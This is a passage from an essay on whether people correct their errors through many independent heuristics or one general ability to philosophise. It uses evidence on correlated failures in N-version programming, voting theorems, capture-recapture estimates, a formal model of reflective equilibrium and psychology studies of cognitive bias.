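Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known account of a mind without a central reasoner in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as a society of simple agents, each about as complicated as a small part of a computer program, which together can do what none could do alone. In section 30.8, "Intelligence and Resourcefulness", he marvelled that a person can go through life without ever putting a fork in her eye or leaving by a window instead of the door. He thought the power of intelligence comes from "vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

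Minsky's examples are mistakes that anyone would notice immediately. They suggest that many simple processes can keep people safe in familiar surroundings, but they provide little evidence about errors that all the processes share, since a person could make one of those every day without noticing.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has shown that simple rules can also be surprisingly accurate. One of them, take-the-best, chooses between two options using only the most reliable clue that distinguishes them. Someone guessing which of two German cities is larger, for example, might ask which has a football team in the top league, and look no further if only one does. Gigerenzer and colleagues compared this rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues, on twenty real-world problems. Regression did slightly better on the cases used to fit it, but on new cases take-the-best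 was right about 71 per cent of the time and regression about 68 per cent, because regression had also captured some accidental patterns in the old cases.

This makes it easier to believe that a mind could do well with rough rules. But Gigerenzer compares the mind to a toolbox, from which people select the rule that suits the task. Someone who uses only one rule at a time can't detect its failure by comparing its answer with those of other rules. She avoids error only if she selects well, so whatever does the selecting is already an arbiter.

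### What ten independent checks would achieve

Let *p* be the share of errors that each heuristic misses, either because it also gives the wrong answer or because nobody thinks to apply it. Suppose the heuristics miss errors independently, so that one missing an error makes another no more or less likely to miss it. The share of errors that all *n* heuristics miss is then *p*ⁿ. If ten heuristics each miss half of all errors, all ten would miss only (1/2)¹⁰ of them, or about one in a thousand.

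Now suppose that a share *c* of errors escapes every heuristic, perhaps because they all rest on one mistaken assumption. The share remaining is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.02, about 2.1 per cent of errors go uncaught. Out of 10,000 errors, 200 are missed because no heuristic of this kind could catch them, and about 10 more are missed by chance. Another ten heuristics would catch nearly all of those 10 but none of the 200. Halving *c* would reduce the number of uncaught errors by about 100.

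The share that remains therefore cannot fall below *c*, however many heuristics of the same kind a person has. The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real value of *c* for people, and the selection problem makes it hard to estimate.

Unrelated heuristics, as the 2010 comment described them, will sometimes all miss the same error by chance. Even with *c* = 0, a set of ten would miss about 10 errors in 10,000. To catch everything, the heuristics would have to be arranged so that at least one of them caught each error, and evolution had no obvious reason to arrange them that way.

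### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers have tested whether separate attempts at a problem fail independently. In a technique called N-version programming, several people write programs to the same specification, and the system uses whichever answer most of the programs give. If the programs fail independently, a system of three fairly reliable ones should be extremely reliable.

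*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the best-known test of this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

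Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given how often each program failed, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the point at the vertex either between the other two or at one end. Nothing in the specification encouraged these errors. The students' backgrounds didn't explain them either, because in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis every shared fault occurred at both universities. The most experienced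 programmer of real-time systems shared several faults with the others.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggested that compilers and ordinary testing might catch the unusual mistakes and leave the ones that reflect common misconceptions. Something similar could happen to a person whose heuristics often correct one another. She would remove the errors that only one heuristic makes, and the remaining errors would mostly be ones that all her heuristics make. In the example above, 200 of the 210 remaining errors were of this kind. As her heuristics conflicted less often, she might conclude that she had almost no errors left.

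Combining the programs was still worthwhile. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the possible systems in which three of the programs vote were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't tell us how well any particular combination will work.

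Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. As its first report acknowledged, the experiment was limited because it used one small problem and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It could also overstate or understate how often human heuristics fail together. It could overstate this because all 27 programmers tried to do the same job, whereas a person's rules about money, promises and danger came from different jobs and may have less in common. It could understate it because the programs came from 27 different brains, while all of one person's heuristics share a brain and an upbringing. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports renewed interest in the technique now that language models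 can write programs cheaply, but programs from similar models may share errors too.

### Some questions are hard for everyone

The students never needed to copy one another to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs that people might write which fail on the input *x*. If we choose two programs at random and give them a random input *X*, the probability that both fail is

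E[θ(*X*)²] = (E[θ(*X*)])² + Var(θ(*X*))

Here E means the average over inputs, and Var, the variance, measures how much θ differs across inputs. The first term on the right is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The second is zero if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it raises that rate. Even if the two programmers have had no contact, seeing one program fail gives us some reason to think that the input is hard, and so to expect the other program to fail as well.

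The same reasoning applies to heuristics. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each heuristic misses 10 per cent of them, while the other half are hard, and each heuristic misses 90 per cent. On average, a heuristic still misses half of all errors, as before. But the probability that ten heuristics all miss a hard error is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so all ten miss about 17 per cent of errors overall, compared with about 0.1 per cent if they failed independently.

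Every error in this example can be caught. With 20 heuristics the share falls to about 6 per cent, and with 50 to about a quarter of 1 per cent. A person could therefore have many long-lasting blind spots even if all her heuristics have no assumption in common. The formula with *c* covers the special case in which some errors are impossible to catch and the rest are equally hard to catch.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how variation in the difficulty of inputs affects systems that vote. In one of their examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. An engineer who assumed that programs fail independently would expect five of them to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it would take seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had little evidence about how much difficulty varies in practice, so they chose the numbers themselves. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental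 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, later argued that when failures are supposed to be extremely rare, experiments can't justify assuming independence, even if the engineers know the right answers.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* and found that programs are less likely to fail together if people develop them using different methods. Suppose that half of all errors are about money and half are about people. One kind of heuristic misses 30 per cent of errors about money and 10 per cent of errors about people, while another has these figures the other way round. Two heuristics of the same kind would let 5 per cent of errors get past both of them. With one of each kind, only 3 per cent would get past both, which is less than the 4 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

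The best theoretical argument for the many-heuristics hypothesis may be that different heuristics have different weaknesses. If evolution produced one rule for choosing food and another for judging strangers, one may work well on problems that are hard for the other. But the argument works only if both rules apply to the question, and it is not obvious that a rule for choosing food helps anyone notice a mistake in a theory of probability.

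### Large majorities and mixed teams

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about majority voting. Suppose a jury has to choose between two answers, and each juror independently has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger jury, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, a jury of 11 reaches the right verdict about 75 per cent of the time, and a jury of 101 about 98 per cent. If each juror is right only 40 per cent of the time, a jury of 101 reaches the right verdict about 2 per cent of the time.

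An average accuracy above one half isn't enough to make a large jury reliable. Suppose that 80 per cent of questions are easy, and each juror gets them right with probability 0.7. The other 20 per cent are misleading, as "Is a whale a fish?" was in 1700, and each juror gets them right with probability 0.2. Each juror is then right 60 per cent of the time. But as the jury grows, it becomes nearly certain to be right about the easy questions and wrong about the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 80 per cent, not 100.

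Eckhardt and Lee's voting systems have the same weakness. However many programs vote, the system keeps failing on every input that more than half of all possible programs get wrong. In one of their examples, seven programs work better than fewer or more. Adding programs at first helps correct accidental mistakes, but later it mainly makes a wrong majority more likely on the hardest inputs.

Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem in 2004 that seems to favour variety even over ability. In it, people search for the best solution to a problem by improving on one another's attempts. Suppose a pump can have four designs, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 points. Alice can turn the first design into the third and the second into the fourth, but she can't improve the third. Bob can only turn the third into the fourth. Working alone from a random starting design, Alice averages 35 points and Bob 27.5. Two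 people with Alice's skills still average 35 when they work together, but Alice and Bob together always reach 40.

Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough group of people drawn at random from a big pool will find better designs than the same number of the best individual searchers. One condition is that for every design except the best, somebody in the pool can improve it. A large random group will almost certainly include all of these people, so it won't get stuck before reaching the best design. The best individual searchers all search in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same place.

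In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has hardly any mathematical content, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions. In effect, it compares a group that contains every skill with many copies of one person. Experts in real groups are rarely copies of one another, so the theorem doesn't show that variety is generally better than ability.

The condition that somebody can always improve the design matters even more for the many-heuristics hypothesis. It assumes that the group has no shared blind spot, which is what the hypothesis was supposed to explain. If nobody in the pool could improve the third design, a thousand searchers could get stuck there as easily as Alice. The theorem also assumes that everyone can tell which of two designs is better, but when two moral intuitions conflict, people often disagree about which is better.

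### Deciding which heuristic is right

Catching an error is useful only if the person can tell it from a false alarm. Suppose that each of ten heuristics independently flags 5 per cent of her sound beliefs. About 60 per cent of those beliefs (0.95¹⁰) will escape all ten heuristics, and the other 40 per cent will be flagged at least once. If she holds 900 sound beliefs and 100 mistaken ones, and *p* and *c* are as before, her heuristics will flag about 98 of the mistaken beliefs and 361 of the sound ones. If she gave up every flagged belief, she would lose nearly four sound beliefs for every mistaken one.

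Someone who reasons with many heuristics needs a way to decide between them when they disagree. A 2010 suggestion was that weights or a balance among the heuristics could do this. A defender of the single-ability hypothesis will suspect that this only hides the ability to philosophise inside the weights.

Some simple arbiters can handle a disagreement without judging which side is right. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the signals turn red if the programs disagree. Minsky proposed an equally simple rule for the mind. If the agents that serve a larger agent stay in conflict, the larger agent loses influence to its rivals. A child who can't decide whether to build a tower or knock it down eventually stops playing and goes to look for food.

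Stopping is a good response only when it is safe. A train can wait at a red light, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the most critical systems have no safe state to fall back on. The treasurer would lose little by refusing the loan, but a doctor whose rules of thumb disagree about an unconscious patient still has to judge whether doing nothing is better than acting.

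Counting objections works better than one might expect. The table uses the same ten heuristics and leaves out the errors none of them can catch.

| Objections needed to reject a belief | Catchable errors rejected | Sound beliefs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 99.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 or more | 98.9% | 8.6% |
| 3 or more | 94.5% | 1.2% |
| 6 or more | 37.7% | less than 0.001% |

With a threshold of three, she would reject nearly all the catchable errors and hardly any sound beliefs, without any philosophical insight. Requiring a majority of the heuristics to flag a belief before rejecting it would be much too cautious, because a heuristic that doesn't flag an error may just have missed it.

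A mind could also give more weight to heuristics with better records. If two answers start out equally likely and the heuristics are independent, a heuristic that is right 90 per cent of the time favours its answer by 9 to 1. If five others, each right 60 per cent of the time, all give the opposite answer, together they favour it by only 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, to 1, so the mind should follow the single better heuristic. Ordinary learning from success and failure might produce roughly these weights without any reflection. Waiting can also help, since later events settle some disagreements.

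Crude methods like these seem sufficient for many everyday errors, so the arbiter doesn't need a general ability to philosophise. It can simply count votes, which is an established method, without ever questioning the concepts or assumptions behind them. But these methods need either feedback, which questions about rational choice seldom provide, or heuristics whose false alarms are mostly independent.

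False alarms can also have a common cause. When Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth moves around the Sun, people had at least three objections. They felt no motion, a stone dropped from a tower landed at its foot, and the stars didn't seem to shift as the Earth travelled. A threshold of three objections would have rejected a sound belief. But the first two both assumed that a moving Earth would somehow leave people and stones behind. Galileo questioned this by pointing out that a stone dropped from the mast of a smoothly sailing ship lands at the foot of the mast. It took this argument about motion to show that the two objections should not have counted as independent. Waiting settled the objection about the stars, but it took nearly three centuries. The stars do shift, but they are so far away that astronomers first measured the shift in 1838.

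Galileo's argument is much closer to the kind of philosophising the single-ability hypothesis is about. He questioned an assumption that two of the objections shared, rather than counting the objections or adding another. A mixed account therefore seems more plausible than either pure hypothesis. Crude arbitration could handle most conflicts, and people would need to philosophise when their heuristics share an assumption or have no track record.

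How often the arbiter is right can matter more than the number of heuristics. Let *a* be the probability that the arbiter decides correctly once a heuristic has challenged an error. The share of errors remaining is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × [*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*ⁿ)(1 − *a*)]

With the earlier numbers, the heuristics challenge all but 210 of 10,000 errors. If the arbiter is right 90 per cent of the time, about 1,189 errors remain. Another ten heuristics would reduce this only to about 1,180, whereas an arbiter that was right 95 per cent of the time would reduce it to about 699.

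## Toy experiments that could separate the two hypotheses

Both hypotheses predict that people will correct many of their errors, so we can't use a list of corrections to decide which is true. A simulation is more useful because the programmer knows every error in it and can change one feature of a reasoner at a time. The simulation below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

### Two simulated reasoners

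The simulated world contains 10,000 errors. Reasoner S has a single reflective procedure, which removes an error once S's intelligence, *I*, exceeds the error's difficulty. Most errors are fairly easy. About 37 per cent have a difficulty above 1, 14 per cent above 2, and 5 per cent above 3 (an exponential distribution with a mean of 1). A share *s* of the errors lies outside the procedure's reach at any level of intelligence. The share of errors that S keeps is therefore

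*s* + (1 − *s*) × e^(−*I*)

where e is about 2.718. Under the single-ability hypothesis, *s* is zero.

Reasoner M has *n* heuristics like those in the earlier calculation. A share *c* of errors escapes every heuristic, and each heuristic independently misses half of the rest, so M keeps a share *c* + (1 − *c*) × (1/2)ⁿ of its errors. M's arbiter drops any belief that a heuristic flags, which can't remove a correct belief here because every belief under test is an error.

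If *s* and *c* are both 0.02, S keeps 1,425 errors when its intelligence is about 2.08, and M keeps the same number when it has three heuristics. Each extra heuristic halves M's remaining catchable errors, and each extra 0.69 units of intelligence does the same for S. A child becomes more intelligent and learns more rules of thumb as she grows up, so her record of corrections could look the same whichever reasoner she resembles.

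### Early progress doesn't reveal the floor

The floor is the share of errors that remains however much a reasoner improves. S's floor is *s*. The table compares an S with no floor to one with a floor of 2 per cent.

| Intelligence | Errors left if *s* = 0 | Errors left if *s* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

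At an intelligence of 1, an experimenter would have to test about 6,000 errors before the gap was clearly larger than chance would produce. At an intelligence of 5, 300 errors might be enough, since S should keep about two of them if there is no floor and about eight if there is.

But this assumes that the experimenter knows how hard the errors are. If their mean difficulty is 1.035 instead of 1, an S with no floor also keeps 38.1 per cent of the errors at an intelligence of 1. Running more tests at that level could not then separate the two explanations.

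Progress may seem to stop even when there is no floor. Suppose *s* is zero, but 2 per cent of the errors come from a much harder group with a mean difficulty of 100. At an intelligence of 8, S keeps 1.9 per cent of all errors and seems to have stopped improving, so a civilisation at that level could easily mistake its hardest problems for impossible ones. At an intelligence of 500, S keeps only about 0.01 per cent.

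### Changing one thing at a time

The programmer can tell S and M apart by changing their intelligence and heuristics separately. Both reasoners below start with 1,425 errors. S also has three heuristics but doesn't use them, and M's intelligence doesn't affect what its heuristics miss.

| Change | Errors S keeps | Errors M keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| Double the intelligence | 353 | 1,425 |
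| Double the number of heuristics | 1,425 | 353 |
| Remove one heuristic | 1,425 | 2,650 |

A real reasoner would probably respond to all three changes, so the experimenter would have to compare the sizes of the effects. It is also hard to change only one thing in a person. School, for example, gives a child new rules as well as practice in using the old ones. It is easier with a computer program, because a programmer can give it more time without changing its rules.

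Adding a heuristic can also help show whether intelligence alone has reached a limit. Suppose S has an intelligence of 8 and still has 203 errors, and raising its intelligence to 9 removes only two. If one new heuristic then removes a hundred, those errors could be found, but S's procedure lacked something that a moderate increase in intelligence didn't supply. A very large increase might still have supplied it.

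Removing heuristics one at a time shows how much each contributes that the others can't replace. If removing each of ten heuristics in turn hardly makes a reasoner worse, either the heuristics duplicate one another or something else corrects its errors. Finding one part without which the reasoner corrects nothing wouldn't show that this part is the single ability. Removing M's crude arbiter would have the same effect, because the heuristics would still raise objections but those objections wouldn't lead to corrections.

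The most direct test is to plant a known error in the part that evaluates objections. Suppose the programmer makes each reasoner dismiss all objections to beliefs it acquired before a certain date, and half of its errors are among those beliefs. M will keep at least 5,000 errors however many heuristics it gains, because its arbiter never examines its own rule. If the single-ability hypothesis is true, S should eventually question the rule, repair it and then correct the old beliefs. If greater intelligence only makes S dismiss objections faster, the hypothesis is false of S, assuming that S can philosophise at all.

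### A reasoner that revises its own theory

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) describes a model that comes fairly close to S. It is a programmed reasoner that follows Goodman and Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. In the main example, the reasoner has seven sentences, each of which it can accept, reject or leave open. Some sentences imply others. For instance, sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5, while sentence 2 implies that sentence 4 is false.

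The reasoner starts with a set of commitments, which are sentences it accepts or rejects. It then looks for a theory, which is a few sentences that imply the rest. It scores each pair of theory and commitments on how well the two match, how much the theory explains with few principles, and how close the commitments stay to the original ones. It chooses the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything.

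In one run, the reasoner began by accepting sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5, which contradict one another. Without anyone pointing out the contradiction, it gave up sentence 2, kept the others, and ended with sentence 1 as its only principle. When it began by accepting sentences 3 to 7, two results were equally good, one built on sentence 1 and the other on sentence 2, and the choice between them was random.

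Beisbart and colleagues then ran the model from 500 random sets of commitments, and 95 per cent of the runs ended with the highest possible score. When they varied the importance of the three parts of the score instead, 88 per cent did. The other runs got stuck because the reasoner sometimes has to change its theory and its commitments at the same time to improve, and it only ever changes one at a time.

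In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model on a much larger scale, using 576,000 combinations of starting points, arguments and settings (*Introduction*). Two versions could search every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at each step. The other two could change the attitude towards only one sentence at a time, which is more realistic for a person with limited time.

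This comparison is close to raising intelligence alone, because the search becomes wider while the ideas and the standard of success stay the same. According to the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, 35 to 54 per cent of the narrow searches ended with the highest possible score, compared with 73 to 75 per cent of the wide ones. Wider search therefore helped a lot, but about a quarter of the wide searches still fell short of that score. The four versions also reached only 14 to 49 per cent of the highest-scoring results, so a reasoner may never come across views that are as good as its own by its own standard.

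A reasoner with enough computing power could eliminate the remaining quarter by scoring every combination of theory and commitments and picking the best, so it would never get stuck. Wider search wasn't always better, since under some settings one of the narrow versions reached the highest score more often than any other. Freivogel and Cacean concluded that the results depend too much on the details to say in general how well each version performs.

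The reasoner could also get a perfect score and still have errors. The list of sentences is fixed, so if the truth requires an eighth sentence, the reasoner can't add it, much as Dai's Bayesian machine can't consider a hypothesis missing from its prior. Nothing in the model checks whether simplicity deserves so much weight in the score, either. The model may therefore be a better test of raw intelligence than of the ability to philosophise.

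### Planting errors in real reasoners

An experimenter testing real reasoners can avoid the selection problem by planting errors and counting how many the reasoners find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems reviewed scientific papers containing planted errors. One system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, found about 41 per cent of the 177 errors in astrophysics papers. It found 53 per cent of the numerical errors but only 9 per cent of the citation errors, so the overall figure depends heavily on which errors the experimenters planted.

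Someone has to judge whether a reviewer's comment identifies the planted error, and a vague remark such as "the method needs more justification" might seem to match almost anything. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) addresses this with sham errors. The judges received descriptions of a document's real defects mixed with six descriptions of defects it did not contain, and did not know which were which. If they often match comments to the sham errors, they are too generous. Correcting for this assumes that judges make such mistakes at the same rate with real defects, which may not be true.

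Errors in the same document also tend to be similarly easy or hard to find. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes an experiment in which asking an AI to review computer code twice seemed to help it find planted defects. In two comparisons, the probability of so large a difference arising by luck was about 2 per cent. After a correction for clustered results, the probabilities rose to about 6 and 11 per cent, and the improvement within one group came entirely from a single case.

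Even a perfect result can't show that the floor is exactly zero. Suppose a reasoner finds all 300 planted errors. If it had a 1 per cent chance of missing each one, it would still find them all about 5 per cent of the time, so the experimenter can only conclude that the true share of errors it misses is probably below 1 per cent. With 3,000 errors, the limit would be about 0.1 per cent. For the same reason, *We Fixed the Scorer First* reports a lower bound of only 75 per cent for a result of 100 per cent on 12 cases.

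### Counting errors nobody has found

It would be better to estimate the number of undetected errors without knowing what they are. Ecologists do something similar when they count fish, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. In *Probabilities in Proofreading*, the mathematician George Pólya applied the idea to misprints.

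Suppose one method of checking finds 30 errors and another finds 20, and 15 of these are the same. The second method found half of the errors that the first had found. If the methods are independent, it probably found about half of all the errors, and since it found 20, there should be about 40. In general, if the methods find *a* and *b* errors and have *d* in common, the estimate is

*a* × *b* / *d*

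Here the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 errors. The methods have found 35 different errors between them (30 + 20 − 15), so about five remain undetected.

If we add 60 errors that neither method can detect, the methods still find 30 and 20 errors with 15 in common, so the estimate is still 40, although there are now 100 errors. The estimate would be the same if we added 6,000. The two hypotheses differ over errors like these, so capture and recapture fails in the case where we need it.

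A more sophisticated formula doesn't remove this difficulty, because the lists alone don't contain enough information to determine the size of the whole population. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, explains that we can work out this size only if we assume some independence between the lists.

The estimate can be badly wrong even when both methods have some chance of finding every error. Suppose there are 50 easy errors, which each method finds 90 per cent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 10 per cent of the time. On average, each method finds 50 errors, and 41 of these are found by both. The estimated total is about 61, and the methods have found 59 between them, so only two errors seem to remain when there are actually 41. *Probit models for capture-recapture data* (2014), a study that includes a count of black bears in Michigan, describes this kind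 of variation as a common cause of underestimates of animal numbers.

Methods with opposite strengths make the estimate too high instead. Suppose one method finds 90 per cent of 50 errors about money and 10 per cent of 50 errors about people, while the other finds 10 per cent of the money errors and 90 per cent of the people errors. Each again finds 50 errors, but they share only nine, so the estimate is about 278 instead of 100. The many-heuristics hypothesis relies on methods having different strengths, so if it is true, capture and recapture could greatly exaggerate the number of errors left.

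False alarms can exaggerate it too. If each method in the first example also reports ten errors that aren't there, and none of these appear on both lists, the estimate doubles to 40 × 30 / 15 = 80. This matters when we compare reviewers of philosophical arguments or scientific papers, who often disagree about what counts as an error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compares the paragraphs flagged by three AI reviewers: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of more efficient models counted as one reviewer. All three flagged only about 32 per cent of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. They may have found different errors, or some may have flagged paragraphs without errors.

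Using more methods helps somewhat. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, a study of software inspections, found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates could be much too low. But adding a fifth inspector who has the same blind spot as the other four does not improve the estimate of what they all miss.

*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) proposes the more modest aim of estimating the size of only the part of a population whose members have more than some minimum chance of appearing on a list. Someone could use this approach to estimate how many errors people have at least a 5 per cent chance of noticing in a year. That estimate would be useful, but it would leave out every self-shadowing blind spot, because the chance of noticing one unaided is zero.

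A list of known errors can reveal a gap that capture and recapture would miss. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports a test of two language models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. Neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend. If the researchers had only compared the two models' lists, these errors would not have affected the estimate. They found the gap because they already had a list of errors from another source, but nobody has such a list for errors that all people share.

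### What a toy model can prove

A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* suggested challenging the single-ability hypothesis, which was put forward as a hope in 2010, by building a toy model of a system that can philosophise but still fails in some cases. One such system would be enough to refute the hypothesis, because it is about every mind that can philosophise. Dai's Bayesian machine isn't quite a counterexample, because it can't philosophise.

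Whenever a toy system fails, a defender of the general ability hypothesis could reply that it lacked the real ability to philosophise. But if she says this about every failure, her hypothesis becomes true by definition, so she and her critics would have to agree beforehand on what counts as having the ability. They might require, for example, that the system have replaced one of its own concepts and one of its own rules while working on problems its programmer didn't prepare it for.

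We might learn little about people even from a fair counterexample. Blind cave fish are a counterexample to the claim that all fish can see, but we can't learn from them how well trout see. To apply a toy model to humans, we would need evidence from studies of people that human reflection works in a similar way.

The model's conclusion may also be one of its assumptions. At high intelligence S keeps 2 per cent of its errors because the programmer set *s* to 0.02, and M has a floor because *c* isn't zero. These models show what would follow from a floor and which experiments might detect it, but they give no reason to believe one exists. Freivogel and Cacean's result is more informative because they chose how the reasoners search and had to run the program to find out that a quarter of the wide searches get stuck.

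The designer's own errors are harder to deal with. Suppose Luca Pacioli could have programmed a simulation in 1494 to study how people learn to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. He would have marked his own answer of about 43 coins as correct and taken points from a simulated reasoner who discovered Pascal's answer of 48. He might then have concluded that too much reflection makes people worse at dividing stakes.

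He could still have learned something by looking at the wrong answers. If many reasoners he had built in different ways all arrived at 48, he would have had good reason to check his own answer.

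## What studies of people show

Psychologists can induce errors in people almost as easily as a programmer can plant them in a simulation. They write a problem with a known trap, give it to a few hundred people, and count how many fall for it. This method avoids the selection problem. Psychologists can then check whether intelligent people, trained philosophers or groups make the error less often.

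### Intelligence and the classic biases

People's choices can change when the same options are worded differently, a framing effect that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. Suppose 800 people will die of a disease unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a 1 in 4 chance of saving everyone and a 3 in 4 chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme. If the experimenter says instead that 600 people will die under the certain programme, most people prefer the gamble.

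Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. These included framing effects, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it), neglect of base rates (ignoring how common something is to begin with), and myside bias (judging evidence in favour of what one already thinks). In a further experiment, cognitive ability predicted who avoided some other errors, such as belief bias (accepting a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true) and denominator neglect (for example, preferring a draw with 8 winning tickets in 100 to a draw with 1 in 10).

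The design of the experiments explains part of this pattern. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from the same research group, many of the classic biases are quite independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the problem. Someone who reads only that 200 people will be saved could reasonably prefer either programme. Her error is that she would have chosen differently if she had read the other version, but she never sees that version and so has nothing to compare her answer with.

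These findings count against the idea that intelligence alone is enough to find errors. Intelligence seems to help people resolve a conflict once they notice it, but to do much less to make them look for one. In terms of the many-heuristics hypothesis, it helps people judge between objections but does not supply them. However, these studies measured intelligence rather than the ability to philosophise, so they provide little evidence against the single-ability hypothesis.

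Myside bias is harder for an optimist to explain away, because the participants knew that other people disagreed with them. In one large study of American students, researchers found the bias on 15 policy questions. The bias was no smaller in the more able half of the students than in the less able half on any of the 15.

Effects of intelligence are harder to detect among university students, because universities select for it. If ability and some bias had a correlation of 0.4 in the whole population, and students varied only half as much in ability, the correlation among students would be about 0.21, which a small study could easily miss. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college. People with better scores on an abstract reasoning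 test avoided two of the classic errors more often, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.39. Participants also saw the competing answers side by side, so it is hard to tell how much the wider sample contributed to these correlations and how much the easier comparison did.

When intelligent people do better, they may not be reflecting more. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, Thompson and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge problems sometimes by the statistics and sometimes by a stereotype that pointed the other way. For the more able participants, the statistics interfered when they tried to judge by the stereotype, whether or not they had to answer quickly. Probabilities seem to have become intuitive for them. This fits the many-heuristics hypothesis slightly better, since a principle practised until it is automatic is another heuristic, although somebody had to discover it first.

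### Seeing bias in other people

Most people think they are less biased than others. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, which is narrower than the "blind spots" discussed so far. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several biases to students and asked how prone they and the average student were to each one. The gap between the two answers was larger among students who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability and thoughtfulness.

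The students who said they were least prone to certain biases did not generally do better than other students on problems that tested for those biases, though an individual student who says she is less biased than average might still be right.

A *New Yorker* article by Jonah Lehrer, "Why Smart People Are Stupid", told readers that intelligent people are more prone to biases. As the LessWrong post *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out, West and his co-authors had said no such thing. They wrote that most biases become less common as ability rises and that the bias blind spot is unusual in going the other way. (This is a rosier summary than the 2008 results suggest, and the difference depends largely on which biases one counts and whether participants can compare the two versions of a problem.)

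This is the closest thing in the psychological literature to a self-shadowing blind spot. Like the overconfident philosophers Dai worried about, someone who is sure she is unbiased has little reason to check. But she can still think well enough to take the tests and look at her score. The result is evidence that intelligence doesn't cure overconfidence about one's own reasoning. It is weaker evidence that intelligence causes this overconfidence, because intelligent students may instead be generalising from years of getting better marks than their classmates.

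### When a calculation threatens a belief

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, looked at what people do with their ability when they would dislike the answer. About 1,100 American adults saw a small table of results and had to say what the study in it had found. For some of them the study was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
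|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

About 75 per cent of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm. This is easy to miss because the largest figure, 223, is the number of patients who used the cream and got better. People who were good with numbers were much more likely to notice the harm.

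Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Now the answers depended on politics. Conservatives tended to misread a table in which the ban reduced crime, and liberals tended to misread one in which it didn't. This gap between the parties was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people do the harder calculation selectively, when they don't want to accept the easy answer.

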